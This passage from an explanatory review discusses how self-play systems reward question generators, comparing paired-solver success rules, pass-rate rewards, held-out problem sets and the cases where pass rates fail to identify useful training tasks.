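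The rule resembles PAIRED's, but either solver may be the one that succeeds. If their pass rates on a question are a and b, the chance of a successful session is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

For two equally good solvers, this is twice the learnability. A question that both solve half the time would succeed in 50% of sessions without revealing any difference between them. The best model succeeded less often than that, so models often miss even this easier target. A long calculation could also succeed this way, provided Gemini gets the same answer three times.

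Pratt and colleagues also trained a model on this task alone, without rewarding it for answering questions correctly. The model improved on difficult mathematics tests, which suggests that judging how hard a question is uses some of the same skills as solving it.

### The case for pass rates

A pass rate needs only a handful of attempts, which the solver may have to make anyway, and gives each question its own score before any training. SOAR's 16 training runs, by contrast, produce at most four different rewards for 256 questions. A pass rate also needs no held-out problems. SOAR used 359 hard problems with known answers to reward its MATH generators, while R-Zero starts with none. The choice of held-out problems also determines which improvements count, so a poor choice could steer the generator away from other useful skills.

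Most of this training also needs a mix of successes and failures, which is why *Frontier Learning* keeps generating new problems as the model improves. CompassPlay gives its cosine reward only to questions with at least one success and one failure, and Bailey and colleagues multiply their Guide's score by a pass-rate reward. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) trains a solver for one target problem. The generator sees the target in its prompt, which keeps its questions relevant, and the program controls difficulty by favouring earlier questions whose pass rates fall within a set range.

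Pass rates can fail to identify useful training tasks. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with a different reinforcement learning method, its attempts at each theorem became nearly identical, so pass rates clustered at 0 and 1 and the generator had almost no reward to learn from. A solver may also be ready to learn a task that it currently fails every time. *SWE-growth* (2026) examined software repairs that a model had failed on every attempt. After 12 training steps on another model's solutions, the original model solved three of five such tasks on some attempts.
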